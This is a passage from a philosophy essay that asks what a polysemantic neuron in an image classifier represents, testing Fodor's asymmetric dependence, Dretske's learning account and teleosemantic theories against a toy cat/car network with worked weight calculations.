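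Ramsey's main target is the "receptor", a state that is said to represent something because it responds reliably to that thing and then affects other states. He thinks such a state is only a relay, and that we could explain what it does equally well without mentioning content. He does accept representations that work as parts of an inner model. To illustrate the difference, he imagines cars on an S-shaped track. One steers away from a wall when the wall pushes in a rod. Another has a rudder that follows a groove, and the groove serves as a map of the bends. He thinks only the second car uses something that stands for the track.

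Unit 55 looks like a receptor, and nobody has found that it is part of a model of anything. N in the two-neuron network is a relay, since it adds two numbers and passes on the result.

The most direct reply is that detectors do represent. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, calls this the liberal view, and its supporters extend it to cells as simple as the light receptors in the eye. Artiga's example of a detector is a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. Bats emit ultrasound when hunting, so the cricket can escape by reacting to the cell. A liberal can say that the cricket's escape succeeds or wastes effort because the cell is right or wrong about ultrasound. Ramsey could answer that the presence or absence of ultrasound already explains this.

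Another reply is that the line between detectors and maps is hard to draw. On a common definition, a structural representation is a set of states whose relations match relations in the world, where the match explains how the system succeeds at some task. Artiga points out that the cricket's cell meets this definition on one reading. Its firing rate when on might be 50 times its rate when off, and the frequency of ultrasound might be 20,000 times that of ordinary noise, so "higher" in the cell matches "higher" in the world. To exclude the cell, Artiga considers a stricter definition that requires the system to use the relation between the states, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map. The cricket responds to each state separately, without using the relation between them.

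In the two-neuron network, N alone fails the stricter definition, as the cricket's cell does. But the cat readout subtracts M from N, so it uses the relation between them. N is more active than M exactly when there is a cat and no dog. The pair therefore arguably qualifies as a structural representation, which would make N part of a larger vehicle and not a mere relay. This result may reflect the definition more than the network. Artiga doubts that any version of the definition supports Ramsey's side, since loose versions count detectors as structural representations and strict ones may get their plausibility from the extra conditions. Morgan, in another reply to Ramsey, argues that even plants have structural representations, so having them can't be what is special about minds.

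Other philosophers accept that receptors represent, but only in some systems. *Representation Re-construed* argues that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they think of as organisms, and that this is why they don't accept the absurd consequences Ramsey draws from the receptor notion. On this view, a cricket's neurons might represent, but it's a stretch to think of InceptionV1 as an organism. Ward (2026) takes up Ramsey's challenge for states whose role is to bring something about, and holds that such a state represents only if it can contribute to an outcome through different kinds of behaviour. Unit 55 isn't a state of that type, but the condition suggests what an adequate job description might look like, and simply passing on a number would not meet it.

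### Egan and content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that talking about representations is useful, but that no special relation connects a state to what it is about. In a Brains Blog summary of her book *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none at all, and that people attribute content for practical purposes. She calls such an attribution a gloss, meaning an informal description.

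Her example of the underlying theory is a system that adds. We match its physical states with numbers, so that the inputs stand for the numbers added and the output for their sum. According to Egan, there is little point in asking whether the states really represent those numbers, because the matching is just a way of describing how the system's causes and effects are organised. The theory also includes facts about the environment, such as which objects usually set off which states. Together, these parts of the theory explain why the system succeeds, without any mention of content.

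The theory would be that N computes ReLU(c + k) in surroundings where cats and cars determine its inputs, and "cat or car" would be a gloss on this. A researcher explaining how the network identifies cats might prefer to say that N means "cat" when M is silent. Egan makes the same point about a frog's brain state that occurs when there is a fly nearby. A theorist may choose to say that it means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the mechanism it uses to catch prey.

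Strictly speaking, Egan holds that unit 55 does have content, but only relative to a gloss, and that whether it is accurate is also relative to the gloss. Orlandi (2026), in a review of *Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's view as an alternative to both realism, on which contents are really there, and fictionalism, on which they are a useful pretence.

A commenter called Wolfgang objected that choosing which correlations matter already involves interpretation. Calling something a prey-catching mechanism, for example, assumes a good deal about what it does. Egan replied that scientists do use content to describe what they want to explain, but that this doesn't mean the explanation has to use content too. That seems logically right, though a particular explanation might still need content.

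Egan holds that content belongs to the scientific theory itself only if it is naturalistic and essential, meaning that scientists use it to tell one representation from another. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts these strict conditions and argues that content meets them in at least some neuroscience studies. That reply doesn't automatically cover image classifiers. For unit 55, a realist would need to show that an explanation in terms of weights and activations leaves something out, and in the two-neuron network it's hard to see what that could be.

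Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a different point. Egan is a realist about vehicles but not about their contents, and they call these positions "uneasy bedfellows". The neuron shows why someone might be uneasy, since the natural way to decide whether the vehicle is N alone or N and M together is to look for whichever has a definite content.

### Several contents in one pattern

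Hacohen and Vishne also deny that neural states have contents independently of us, but for a different reason. They start from cases in which one neural state has several contents. In their main example, an experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched red and green dots moving left or right, and a cue told them to report either the colour or the direction. Most of the neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to a mixture of variables. But the activity of the whole population varied with colour and with motion along roughly independent dimensions, even when the monkey was supposed to ignore one of them. Researchers could therefore read off both from the same activity, and Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the same state represents both.

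They think this creates a problem because representation is exclusive. A state that represents colour represents only colour, just as, in most countries, a person legally married to one spouse is married to nobody else. But someone could have two spouses if each marriage were under a different country's law. Similarly, a state can have two contents if each is relative to something different, such as a different direction in the population's activity or a different function.

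Hacohen and Vishne accept that nature supplies these different functions and directions. But they argue that each content depends on considering one of them and ignoring the other, and that nature doesn't do this. Researchers do it when they decide to study colour or motion, so the contents of neural representations depend partly on researchers' interests. Hacohen and Vishne call this role modest and apply their conclusion only to the representations that neuroscientists talk about. They don't claim that thoughts lack contents of their own.

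This argument allows N to have a content. They explicitly accept disjunctive contents, so N could represent "cat or car" and nothing else, which would be exclusive. They also use a pair of neurons to show that a neuron that mixes two features tracks neither, while the pair tracks both. Their problem about several contents therefore arises for N and M together, whose joint activity carries information about cats, cars and dogs. They extend the conclusion to neural representations in general because they think neuroscience should have one notion of representation. That preference is reasonable, but it is a much weaker argument than the one about exclusivity.

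A realist can also resist the argument about exclusivity. Someone can be married to Ann under French law and to Beth under Brazilian law, and both facts hold at once, whether or not anyone is thinking about France. Likewise, if a state represents colour relative to one function and motion relative to another, both could be facts, and a researcher's interest would only determine which one the researcher writes about. In reply to a similar suggestion, Hacohen and Vishne say that there are still two functions and that nothing in nature singles one out. But a realist who says that content is always relative to a function doesn't need nature to single one out.

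The realist could also deny that the contents share a vehicle. In the two-neuron network, the difference N − M and the sum N + M are different quantities, and each could be a vehicle with its own content. Hacohen and Vishne count the population's whole state as the vehicle because neither quantity belongs to a single neuron, but that is compatible with treating each direction as a vehicle.

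## What does Fodor's theory say about the neuron?

If unit 55 has a content that doesn't depend on researchers' interests, some fact about the unit and its causes must determine that content. Fodor thought this fact was which cause is most basic. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, the other causes trigger the state only because the basic one does, and not the other way round.

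According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the core of the theory is that a state "X" means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. For all Ys that are not Xs, if Ys as such cause "X"s, their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment and isn't a matter of which link came first.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, points out that each law in Fodor's theory covers one symbol in one individual's head, that it can have exceptions, and that learning, ageing or injury can create or destroy it. So a law that cats trigger a particular neuron in a particular network would not be odd. It's less clear that a neuron is the kind of thing the theory is about. Fodor assumed that people think in a "language of thought" of language-like inner symbols, and nobody has shown that unit 55 is one of these.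 But the theory's conditions involve only causes and laws, so we can still apply them to the unit.

To test whether one causal link depends on another, Fodor usually imagined breaking one and asked whether the other would remain. Suppose a person's "dog" state occurs whenever something looks enough like a dog. If a doglike look stopped triggering the state, neither dogs nor foxes would trigger it. If the person learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop triggering it but dogs would not. The fox link depends on the dog link and not the other way round, so the state means "dog", and the person makes a mistake when a fox triggers it.

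Fodor includes the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Fodor therefore considers only what would happen now if a link broke, not how the link arose. On his theory, it doesn't matter whether training made a neuron respond to cats before cars, though the order might matter to a theory based on function.

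Greenberg lists two further conditions whose status was never fully settled. One requires that Xs have actually caused some "X"s, and Fodor later dropped it. The other, robustness, requires that something other than Xs also causes "X"s. Fodor thought robustness separated symbols from natural signs such as smoke, because "horse" still means horse when a cow on a dark night triggers it.

### Deleting a connection

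In the two-neuron network, N = ReLU(c + k), so we can break the link from cats or from cars by setting the weight on c or k to zero.

Without the cat connection, N = ReLU(k), so a cat leaves N at 0 and a car still takes it to 1. Without the car connection, N = ReLU(c), and the results are reversed. Neither link depends on the other. On Fodor's theory, N therefore doesn't mean "cat", because cars trigger it even without the cat link. It doesn't mean "car" either, because cats trigger it even without the car link.

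We can also see what an error would look like. Until now, c has simply been 1 or 0. Suppose instead that it comes from an earlier neuron with two inputs, e for slit-pupilled eyes and f for a furry face:

c = ReLU(0.4e + 0.6f)

A cat has both the furry face and the eyes, so c is 1. A red panda has only the furry face, so c is 0.6, and N also fires at 0.6.

| Connection deleted | N for a cat | N for a red panda | N for a car |
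|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| cat input to N | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| car input to N | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| furry-face input to c | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the furry-face connection stops red pandas from activating the neuron but only weakens its response to cats. No deletion stops cats while leaving red pandas able to activate it, because cats also have furry faces, so they activate it whenever red pandas do. The red panda link therefore depends asymmetrically on the cat link, as the fox link does on the dog link.

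The network also avoids a standard objection to the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "dog" state is some set of chemical events in the brain, and it's hard to see why foxes could cause those events only because dogs can. It would be circular to answer that the state means "dog" and that we associate foxes with dogs. For N, the explanation is that cats and red pandas use the same connection, which is a fact about the wiring.

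### One content for each root?

A root is a cause whose link to N depends on no other link. N has two roots, cats and cars. The link from something that looks a little like a car, such as a golf buggy, might depend on the car link, as the red panda's link depends on the cat link. So the theory seems easy to extend by giving N one content for each root, "cat" and "car".

Fodor's conditions, as they stand, don't allow N to be ambiguous between cat and car. If N meant both, its link to cats and its link to cars would each have to depend asymmetrically on the other, which is impossible. A defender could say that an ambiguous English word like "bank" corresponds to two inner symbols, each with its own basic link, so no inner symbol is ambiguous. But N is one neuron. We could treat "N firing while M is silent" and "N firing along with M" as two symbols, but we'd need a reason to divide N's firings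 that way, and Mariano argues that Fodor has no principled account of what counts as the symbol.

Alternatively, we could loosen the second condition so that every other link must either depend asymmetrically on the X link or be independent of it. "Cat" then passes, because the red panda link depends on the cat link and the car link is independent of it. "Car" passes too. "Red panda" fails, because the cat link is neither dependent on the red panda link nor independent of it.

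This gives the answer we'd expect, but it lets too many things count as meanings. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected to the original theory on the grounds that a microelectrode or a drug could probably trigger almost any brain state directly, whether or not dogs could. If so, few brain states would meet the original conditions. Under the looser version, the electrode becomes another root, and nearly every state means "electrode" as well as whatever else it means. The same goes for N, since a researcher can delete both connections and then set its activation to 1. We could count only causes that act through N's inputs, and we can state that rule without mentioning meaning, but it's still an addition to the theory.

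In another of Mariano's examples, the written word "cow" reliably makes people think the word "cow", and would do so even if cows themselves didn't. Under the looser rule, the symbol would mean both the animal and its own spelling. Mariano thinks no one should even consider avoiding the problem by calling the symbol ambiguous.

### Does "cat or car" meet the conditions?

The answer depends on two details that make no difference to most discussions of the theory.

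Sources word the second condition of Fodor's theory differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to "all Ys that are not Xs", and Greenberg's version is similar. If X is "cat or car", this exempts cats, because every cat is a cat or a car. Mariano instead writes "For all Y not = X". Being a cat is a different property from being a cat or a car, so on this wording the cat link has to depend on the "cat or car" link.

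The other question is what it takes to break a law about cats or cars. We could say that the law breaks as soon as either cats or cars stop triggering N, or only once both have stopped.

The table shows the results for three contents under each combination, assuming that a papier-mâché dog also triggers the "dog" state and that a red panda also triggers N.

| Content | Wording | Law breaks if either cause stops | Law breaks only if both stop |
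|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | not = X | passes | fails |
| "dog" | not Xs | passes | passes |
| "dog or fox" | not = X | fails | fails |
| "dog or fox" | not Xs | fails | passes |
| "cat or car" | not = X | fails | passes |
| "cat or car" | not Xs | fails | passes |

Suppose the "cat or car" law breaks if either cats or cars stop triggering N. Deleting the car connection then breaks the law, but cats and red pandas still trigger N, so they don't depend on it. Suppose instead that the law breaks only if both stop. Deleting both connections then breaks it, and cats, cars and red pandas all stop triggering N. But each of the three can be cut off separately without breaking the law, so all three depend on it asymmetrically, and "cat or car" passes Fodor's test.

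But if a disjunctive law breaks only when both causes stop, the theory no longer solves the dog and fox case. On one wording, "dog" fails, because the "dog" law and the "dog or fox" law can only break together. On the other, "dog" and "dog or fox" both pass, so the disjunction problem returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's solution relies on the claim that the "dog or fox" law could break while dogs still triggered the state, which is possible only if losing the foxes is enough to break it. So on the version of the theory that solves the original problem, N does not mean "cat or car".

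If only cats and cars ever trigger N, however, "cat or car" passes automatically on the "not Xs" wording, because there is no Y left to test. This shows very little, since any state would pass in the same way if we took its content to be a list of everything that triggers it. Greenberg describes the robustness condition as a way of ruling out such empty passes.

Fodor could not easily have objected that no law is about anything as odd as cats-or-cars, because his theory needs laws about odd things. The "shirt" state can mean "shirt" only if a law connects it with shirts, and Greenberg notes that Fodor accepted such laws. A better objection relies on the words "as such" in the second condition. Small horses trigger the "horse" state, but Fodor thought they do so as horses, not as small horses. Likewise, a cat triggers N through a connection that no car uses, so it seems to trigger N as a cat,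 not as a cat-or-car.

### Jade, water and robot cats

*Covariance II* explains Fodor's theory with a person whose "mouse" state is also triggered by shrews. It adds that a state can have a disjunctive content if its causes are "on a par", which seems to describe N. But causes can be on a par either because each depends on the other or because neither does, and most of the literature is about mutual dependence.

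The usual example is jade. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering a person's "jade" state would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. The state therefore can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it can't mean "jade" either, because the jade link would also break if the other two did, and vice versa. This is awkward, because "jade" seems to be the right answer. By the encyclopedia's own wording, jadeite should be exempt here, since it is jade, but the discussion counts it anyway.

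Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, draws a different conclusion from a similar case. Two communities live in separate parts of a wood, one with ordinary water and the other with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Neither community knows any chemistry or can reach the other. Fodor held that "water" in one person's head means H₂O, while the matching symbol in a twin's head means XYZ. Aydede argues that both symbols mean "H₂O or XYZ".

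In a footnote, Fodor suggested that "water" means only H₂O for someone who could never reach any XYZ in a lifetime, but means "H₂O or XYZ" for someone who has missed nearby XYZ only by accident. So he accepted disjunctive contents in some circumstances. Aydede thinks there is no principled way to separate the two cases. For instance, a community with H₂O and one with XYZ might be joined by a mountain pass that is open but taboo, or their descendants might learn to make the journey twenty generations later.

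Fodor answered mainly that people have a policy of using "water" only for the same kind of stuff as the local samples, so they would keep the word for H₂O in a world where they could tell the liquids apart. Aydede objects that this is circular for mental symbols, because having a policy already involves meaning. And people who can tell the liquids apart have learned some chemistry, which changes what triggers the symbol. The theory is about what depends on what now, so we have to consider people as they are, unable to tell the liquids apart. Each link then depends on the other, and Aydede concludes that the content is disjunctive. He adds that this result may be welcome.

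Fodor compared the water case with the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's objection about cats and robot cats. That objection is serious for an image classifier. If a robot looked exactly like a cat, photographs of the two could have identical pixels, and no change to the weights would make the network respond to only one of them. A person could open up the robot, but InceptionV1 receives only the photograph. It also has no policy of reserving unit 55 for real cats, so Fodor's main answer doesn't apply to it. If Aydede is right, the most specific cat-related meaning unit 55 could have is "cat or robot cat".

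N's case is different because its links to cats and to cars are independent. We could extend Aydede's rule to such cases by joining all the roots with "or". N would then mean "cat or car", and a red panda would still be an error because it isn't a root. But the proposal to give N two contents uses the same roots. From the dependencies among the links, we can work out that there are two roots and that red pandas aren't one of them, but not whether to join the roots into one content or keep them apart. So we can't use the dependencies to choose between the disjunctive answer and the ambiguity answer.

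### Greenberg's stars

Greenberg thinks even the dog and the fox don't show the dependence Fodor needs. His example is a person who mistakes slow-moving comets for stars. Fodor would say we could break the link between comets and "star" by making comets and stars distinguishable, but could break the link between stars and "star" only by changing what the person intends "star" to apply to, which would break the comet link as well.

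But we could also break the star link by changing the stars. If they cooled down, or thick dust surrounded them, they would no longer trigger the "star" state, even though the person hadn't changed, but comets still would. So the comet link doesn't depend on the star link. The person might eventually learn what the changed stars looked like, but under the third condition we ignore this.

Greenberg's reason is that each link runs through a mechanism that lies partly outside the head. For one link to depend asymmetrically on another, its mechanism would have to include all of the other's and something more. But the mechanism linking stars to "star" includes the way stars give off light, which plays no part in the mechanism linking comets to "star". The case is even clearer when the cause is another thought. Thinking about Van Gogh might trigger "star" because of his painting of the night sky,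 and would still do so if every star went dark. Greenberg makes the same argument in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* and calls it more fundamental than the counterexamples other writers had offered.

Greenberg rejects the possible reply that changing the stars only interferes with the star link and doesn't remove it. He argues that if every change counted as interference, no change could remove a link, and every law would hold in every possible world.

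It's hard to list the parts of a mechanism in a brain. In the two-neuron network, we can read most of them off the weights:

- Cats reach N through the eye connection, the furry-face connection and the cat input.
- Red pandas reach N through the furry-face connection and the cat input.
- Cars reach N through the car input.

Part of each link also lies outside the network, in how cats, red pandas or cars look in photographs. The cat and car links share only the final step, in which N adds its inputs and applies ReLU. Neither mechanism contains the other, so the two links are independent by Greenberg's test as well as by the deletion test.

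The tests give different results for red pandas. If cats lost their fur and slit pupils overnight, they would no longer trigger N, but red pandas still would, because no weight would have changed. So on Greenberg's view, red pandas trigger N as independently of cats as cars do, and the theory gives us no reason to call N's response to them a mistake.

*Covariance II* raises a similar objection using mice and shrews. The asymmetry appears only if we break the shrew link by changing how shrews look to the person, and the mouse link by changing how the person responds to a mousy look. If we make the same kind of change in both cases, the result is symmetrical. The chapter allows that Fodor could specify a different rule for each link, but questions whether this would still explain why the state means "mouse".

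The deletion test avoids this fault because it makes the same kind of change every time, and it still shows that N's response to red pandas depends on its response to cats. But it works only because we change nothing outside the network. That would be reasonable if N represented pixel patterns rather than animals, because the part of each mechanism outside the network wouldn't matter then.

But Fodor wanted to avoid the equivalent result for people, that "dog" is about images on the retina. His theory has trouble doing so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If dogs triggered "dog" through just one kind of image, the link between dogs and "dog" would depend asymmetrically on the link between that image and "dog", so "dog" would mean the image. If dogs trigger it through many kinds of image, there may be no basic link at all, since each image's link to "dog" can break without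 the others. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking his theory avoids the problem, but *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes both.

### "All else equal"

Fodor tried to rule out strange ways of breaking a link by requiring that we keep all else equal. Mariano quotes his reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who had pointed out that the letters "cow" could have meant tree. In some possible world, then, trees cause "cow"s and cows don't, so "cow"s seem not to depend on cows. Fodor replied that Block had made two separate changes, stopping cows from causing "cow"s and making trees cause them. A world with only the first change is closer to ours, and Fodor thought that nothing causes "cow"s in that world.

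The same defence would work against someone who said that N doesn't depend on cats because we could rewire it to respond to bicycles, since the bicycle connection would be a second change. But it doesn't help with cars, because the car connection already exists. We only have to delete the cat connection to get a network in which cars trigger N and cats don't. Mariano makes a parallel point about Block's trees. Somebody who remembers a tree with "cow" carved into its bark already has a link from trees to "cow" that doesn't depend on cows.

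It is also doubtful that the defence works against Greenberg. Changing how stars look is one change, just as changing how comets look is.

Fodor later restated the theory in terms of the amount of change. According to Greenberg, the comet link in this version depends asymmetrically on the star link if breaking the star link alone takes more change than breaking the comet link alone. Suppose N's cat weight is 0.5 and its car weight is 1, and we measure change by how far a weight has to move. Breaking the cat link then takes a change of 0.5 and breaking the car link takes 1, so the cat link depends asymmetrically on the car link. N would therefore mean "car", and firing for a cat would always be a mistake. Trained weights are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every polysemantic neuron would represent only the cause with the strongest connection.

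That can't be right, since deleting the stronger connection would do nothing to the weaker one. A defender could avoid this result by counting the deletion of one connection the same as the deletion of another, which is roughly how Greenberg reads Fodor's restatement. Cats and cars then tie, so there are two roots again.

### A cat and a car in the same picture

The deletion test has a further problem with pictures that contain both a cat and a car. Deleting either the cat connection or the car connection only lowers N's activation from 2 to 1, so N still fires. To stop these pictures from triggering N, we have to delete both connections, which also stops cats, cars and red pandas from triggering it. But the link from each of these to N can break while a cat and a car together still trigger N.

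So by the same test that made red pandas depend on cats, everything that triggers N depends asymmetrically on pictures with both a cat and a car. N would then mean "a cat and a car", and it would misrepresent nearly every photograph that makes it fire.

The obvious reply is that a picture of a cat and a car triggers N because it shows a cat and because it shows a car, not because it shows both, since either would be enough. But a cat's eyes and its furry face would each be enough to trigger N too, so the same reasoning seems to rule out "cat" along with "a cat and a car". Restricting contents to natural properties would keep "cat" and exclude cat-and-car pairs, but then the content would depend on which properties are natural as well as on which links depend on which.

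Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for a state to have a certain content, not that they are necessary. If N fails them for "cat", for "car" and for "cat or car", N might still have content for some other reason. He also left open whether any actual mental state meets the conditions. When critics produced real cases that didn't fit, he replied that he was describing a hypothetical case and that "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals".

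Greenberg gives three reasons for rejecting this defence. First, if a theory gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean one thing, then any real state that meets those conditions but means something else refutes the theory. Second, Fodor can't solve the problem of error by stipulating that errors depend on correct uses, because anyone could pick some property, stipulate that correct uses have it and errors don't, and claim the same success. Third, Fodor supported his theory by arguing that dependence in real cases runs the way he says, so it's fair to reply that it doesn't.

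Fodor claims only that his conditions are sufficient for meaning, so he can accept that N fails them for "cat" and for "car" without saying anything about what N means. It is harder for him to accept that N meets them for "a cat and a car", because his theory then implies that N means that. Stipulating a hypothetical case doesn't help, because N is already a hypothetical case, and we have calculated what depends on what from its weights.

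## Do training and use settle what the neuron represents?

Fodor's theory considers only what would trigger a state now. Many of his opponents look instead at the state's history and what it is for. Temperature and air pressure independently affect the height of a column of mercury in a glass tube, much as cats and cars independently trigger N. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same column could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its function determines which one it measures.

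People gave the thermometer its function. A theory of how thoughts get their contents can't rely on people's purposes, so it usually explains functions by a history of selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them because they pump, so pumping is their function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we say it is malfunctioning. Philosophers call theories that explain content this way teleological, or teleosemantic. On such a theory, a state means "dog" if its function is to occur when there is a dog, and the state fails to perform that function when a fox triggers it.

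Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape anything as specific as the firing of particular neurons. If it did, people might be born with ideas of cars and movie stars. Many philosophers therefore think the relevant functions come from learning. Fodor's doubt doesn't apply to unit 55, because training adjusts the weights of every neuron directly.

### Dretske's learning period

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a relation he called indication. A state indicates something if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of that thing given the state is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone is there.

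Smoke indicates fire only if there is a fire, and in the same sense a state can't indicate something falsely. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it acquired the function of indicating. Suppose a child learns to tell dogs from foxes and stuffed dogs, in good light and with a teacher's corrections, until only dogs trigger a certain state. The state's function is then to indicate dogs, so if a fox triggers it years later, that is a mistake.

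Suppose the two-neuron network learns from equal numbers of pictures showing only a cat, only a car or only a dog, and N comes to fire for cats and cars but not dogs. Given that N fires, the probability of a cat is one half and the probability of a cat or a car is one. So N indicates "cat or car" but not "cat". The learning period was supposed to keep foxes out of the content of "dog", but here it includes both causes we are trying to choose between.

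The theory therefore seems to favour the disjunctive answer, but only if nothing else triggered N during training. At the start of training, when the weights are random, a neuron responds to many things. If even one red panda triggered N during the relevant period, N indicated at most "cat, car or red panda". Fodor questioned whether creatures often meet such a strict requirement while they are learning and then go on to make mistakes. Dretske sometimes wrote of a "maximally indicated state", which suggests that indication could come in degrees. But adding a disjunct never makes a disjunction less probable, so we'd still have no reason to leave out red pandas.

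Dretske also required that learning recruit the state to cause some bodily movement. An image classifier's nearest equivalent to a movement is the label it gives. N helps produce the label "cat" for some pictures and "car" for others, so training didn't recruit it for a single effect.

Fodor's own objection begins with when learning ends. Children go on mixing correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and they may never finish learning it. This is less of a problem for a network, because its weights stay fixed after the last update unless somebody resumes training.

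He then imagined a student who finishes learning "dog" and immediately sees a fox, which triggers the state. If the fox had appeared just before the learning ended, it would have triggered the state then too. So we could just as well say that the student learned "dog or fox" and is now right about the fox. The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach "dog", because it would then be using one person's meaning to explain another's.

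This objection is at least as strong for red pandas as for foxes. The last update changes the weights very little, so almost any picture that triggers N just after training would also have triggered it just before that update. Cars triggered N throughout training, so we don't need to imagine a different history for them. That is a serious problem for the view that N means "cat", but not for the view that it means "cat or car".

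A defender could point out that a red panda in the training set would have come with a label. N would have fired at 0.6 and M would have been silent, so the cat readout would have been 0.6 when it should have been 0. The next update would then have weakened N's response to red pandas. A car would not have led to that correction, because N is supposed to be active when the car readout fires. On this view, N's mistakes are the responses that training would have corrected.

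Fodor could reply that the labels play the teacher's role, since people used their knowledge of red pandas to choose them. If so, N's content would depend partly on the people who labelled the pictures. That would be a problem for a theory of human thought, but it seems acceptable for an image classifier, which people built for their own purposes. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

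### Gradient descent as selection

The idea that content depends on what training corrects doesn't require strict indication. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training gives functions to the parts of a language model, much as natural selection does to the parts of animals. The training method, gradient descent, reduces an error called the loss, and they think the function of a set of weights depends on its role in lowering that loss. They admit that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but they think this makes no difference, because both processes give us a sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

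Natural selection also compares many individuals, whereas gradient descent repeatedly revises one network, which is more like learning. Philosophers had already extended the idea of selection to cover learning. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows success conditions to come from natural selection, from what helps a system persist, or from learning based on feedback. The paper treats training as the source of success conditions for language models.

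The two-neuron network shows what gradient descent would strengthen. Suppose N starts with equal weights on all three inputs:

N = ReLU(0.4c + 0.4k + 0.4d)

M and the readouts already have their final weights. The loss is half the sum of the three readouts' squared errors. For each picture, we can calculate how fast the loss would fall if N's activation went up a little. We call this rate the push on N.

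| Picture | N | M | cat, dog and car readouts | Correct readouts | Push on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | +0.6 |
| car | 0.4 | 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0, 1 | +1.2 |
| dog | 0.4 | 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.8 |

The network can't yet tell a car from a dog, because both give N = 0.4 and M = 1. Each weight then changes by

change = η × (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …)

where η is a small fixed number called the learning rate, p is the push from each picture, and x is that weight's input in the same picture. In cat pictures only c is above zero, so they change only the cat weight, and the same goes for cars and dogs. If η is 0.1 and the network sees one picture of each kind, the cat weight rises from 0.4 to 0.46, the car weight rises to 0.52 and the dog weight falls to 0.32. With more training, the weights approach 1, 1 and 0, which gives the original formula for N.

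Training strengthened N's responses to cats and cars and removed its response to dogs. If functions come from selection, N's function is to respond to cats and cars, and it would malfunction if it fired for a dog.

In a larger network, a single input, such as a neuron that detects shiny surfaces, might be active for both cats and cars. The change in its weight is then a sum over cat pictures plus a sum over car pictures. The car pictures can raise the weight even if this makes the network slightly worse at cats, so an increase doesn't show that training favoured both responses.

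Selection can still maintain the weights once they reach 1, 1 and 0 and the pushes are zero. If the car weight slipped to 0.9, each car picture would give a push of +0.2, which would raise it again. Similarly, in biology, selection can remove harmful mutations and so maintain a trait that every member of a species already has.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic worry. Teleosemantic theories explain the contents of states in a system that already uses them, so they can't explain how a system first comes to use states that way. My calculation has the same limitation, because I assumed that the readouts were already in place. All the layers of InceptionV1 started out random and changed together, so early in training unit 55 had no cat detector to help. I don't think this prevents the unit from having a function at the end of training. Some philosophers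 of biology hold that functions depend on recent selection, and by the last stage of training the later layers were using the unit in settled ways.

A theory based on history also has an odd consequence for the two-neuron network. We wrote down its weights instead of training it, so it would lack contents that an identical network with learned weights would have. The standard example is Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by chance. On these theories his brain states have no content, which many people find hard to believe. Defenders reply that intuitions about an imaginary case can't tell us what content is, just as early chemists' intuitions couldn't have told them what water is. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks he would acquire them as he learned from feedback. To avoid this complication, let's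 suppose that the two-neuron network learned its weights by training.

### Was the response to cars a by-product?

A heart makes a thumping noise when it pumps, but the noise isn't part of its function. Unit 55's response to cars might be a similar by-product, though the usual explanations of polysemantic neurons don't imply this. If cats and cars share the unit because sharing saves neurons, both responses are useful, and even if they came to share it by accident, training may have strengthened each response. The response to cars would be a by-product if no later layer used it and it came either from the random starting weights or from connections that training strengthened only because they helped detect cats.

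The obvious test is ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. Researchers could set the unit's activation to zero only for photographs of cars and check whether the network got worse at labelling them, then do the same for cats. They would have to test the two separately because turning the unit off altogether would remove both responses. If silencing the unit on cars made no difference, its response to cars would look like a by-product. If silencing it improved the labels, the response would be a harmful leftover. In the two-neuron network, silencing N on cars leaves M firing alone, so the network labels every car a dog.

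Ablation shows whether a response is useful now, but a response could be useful even if training didn't favour it. To check whether training favoured the response to cars, researchers could retrain the network from the same starting weights without any photographs of cars. If the unit still responded to cars just as strongly, photographs of cars hadn't shaped that response. Researchers could also save copies of the weights during training and add up the weight changes due to cats and to cars separately.

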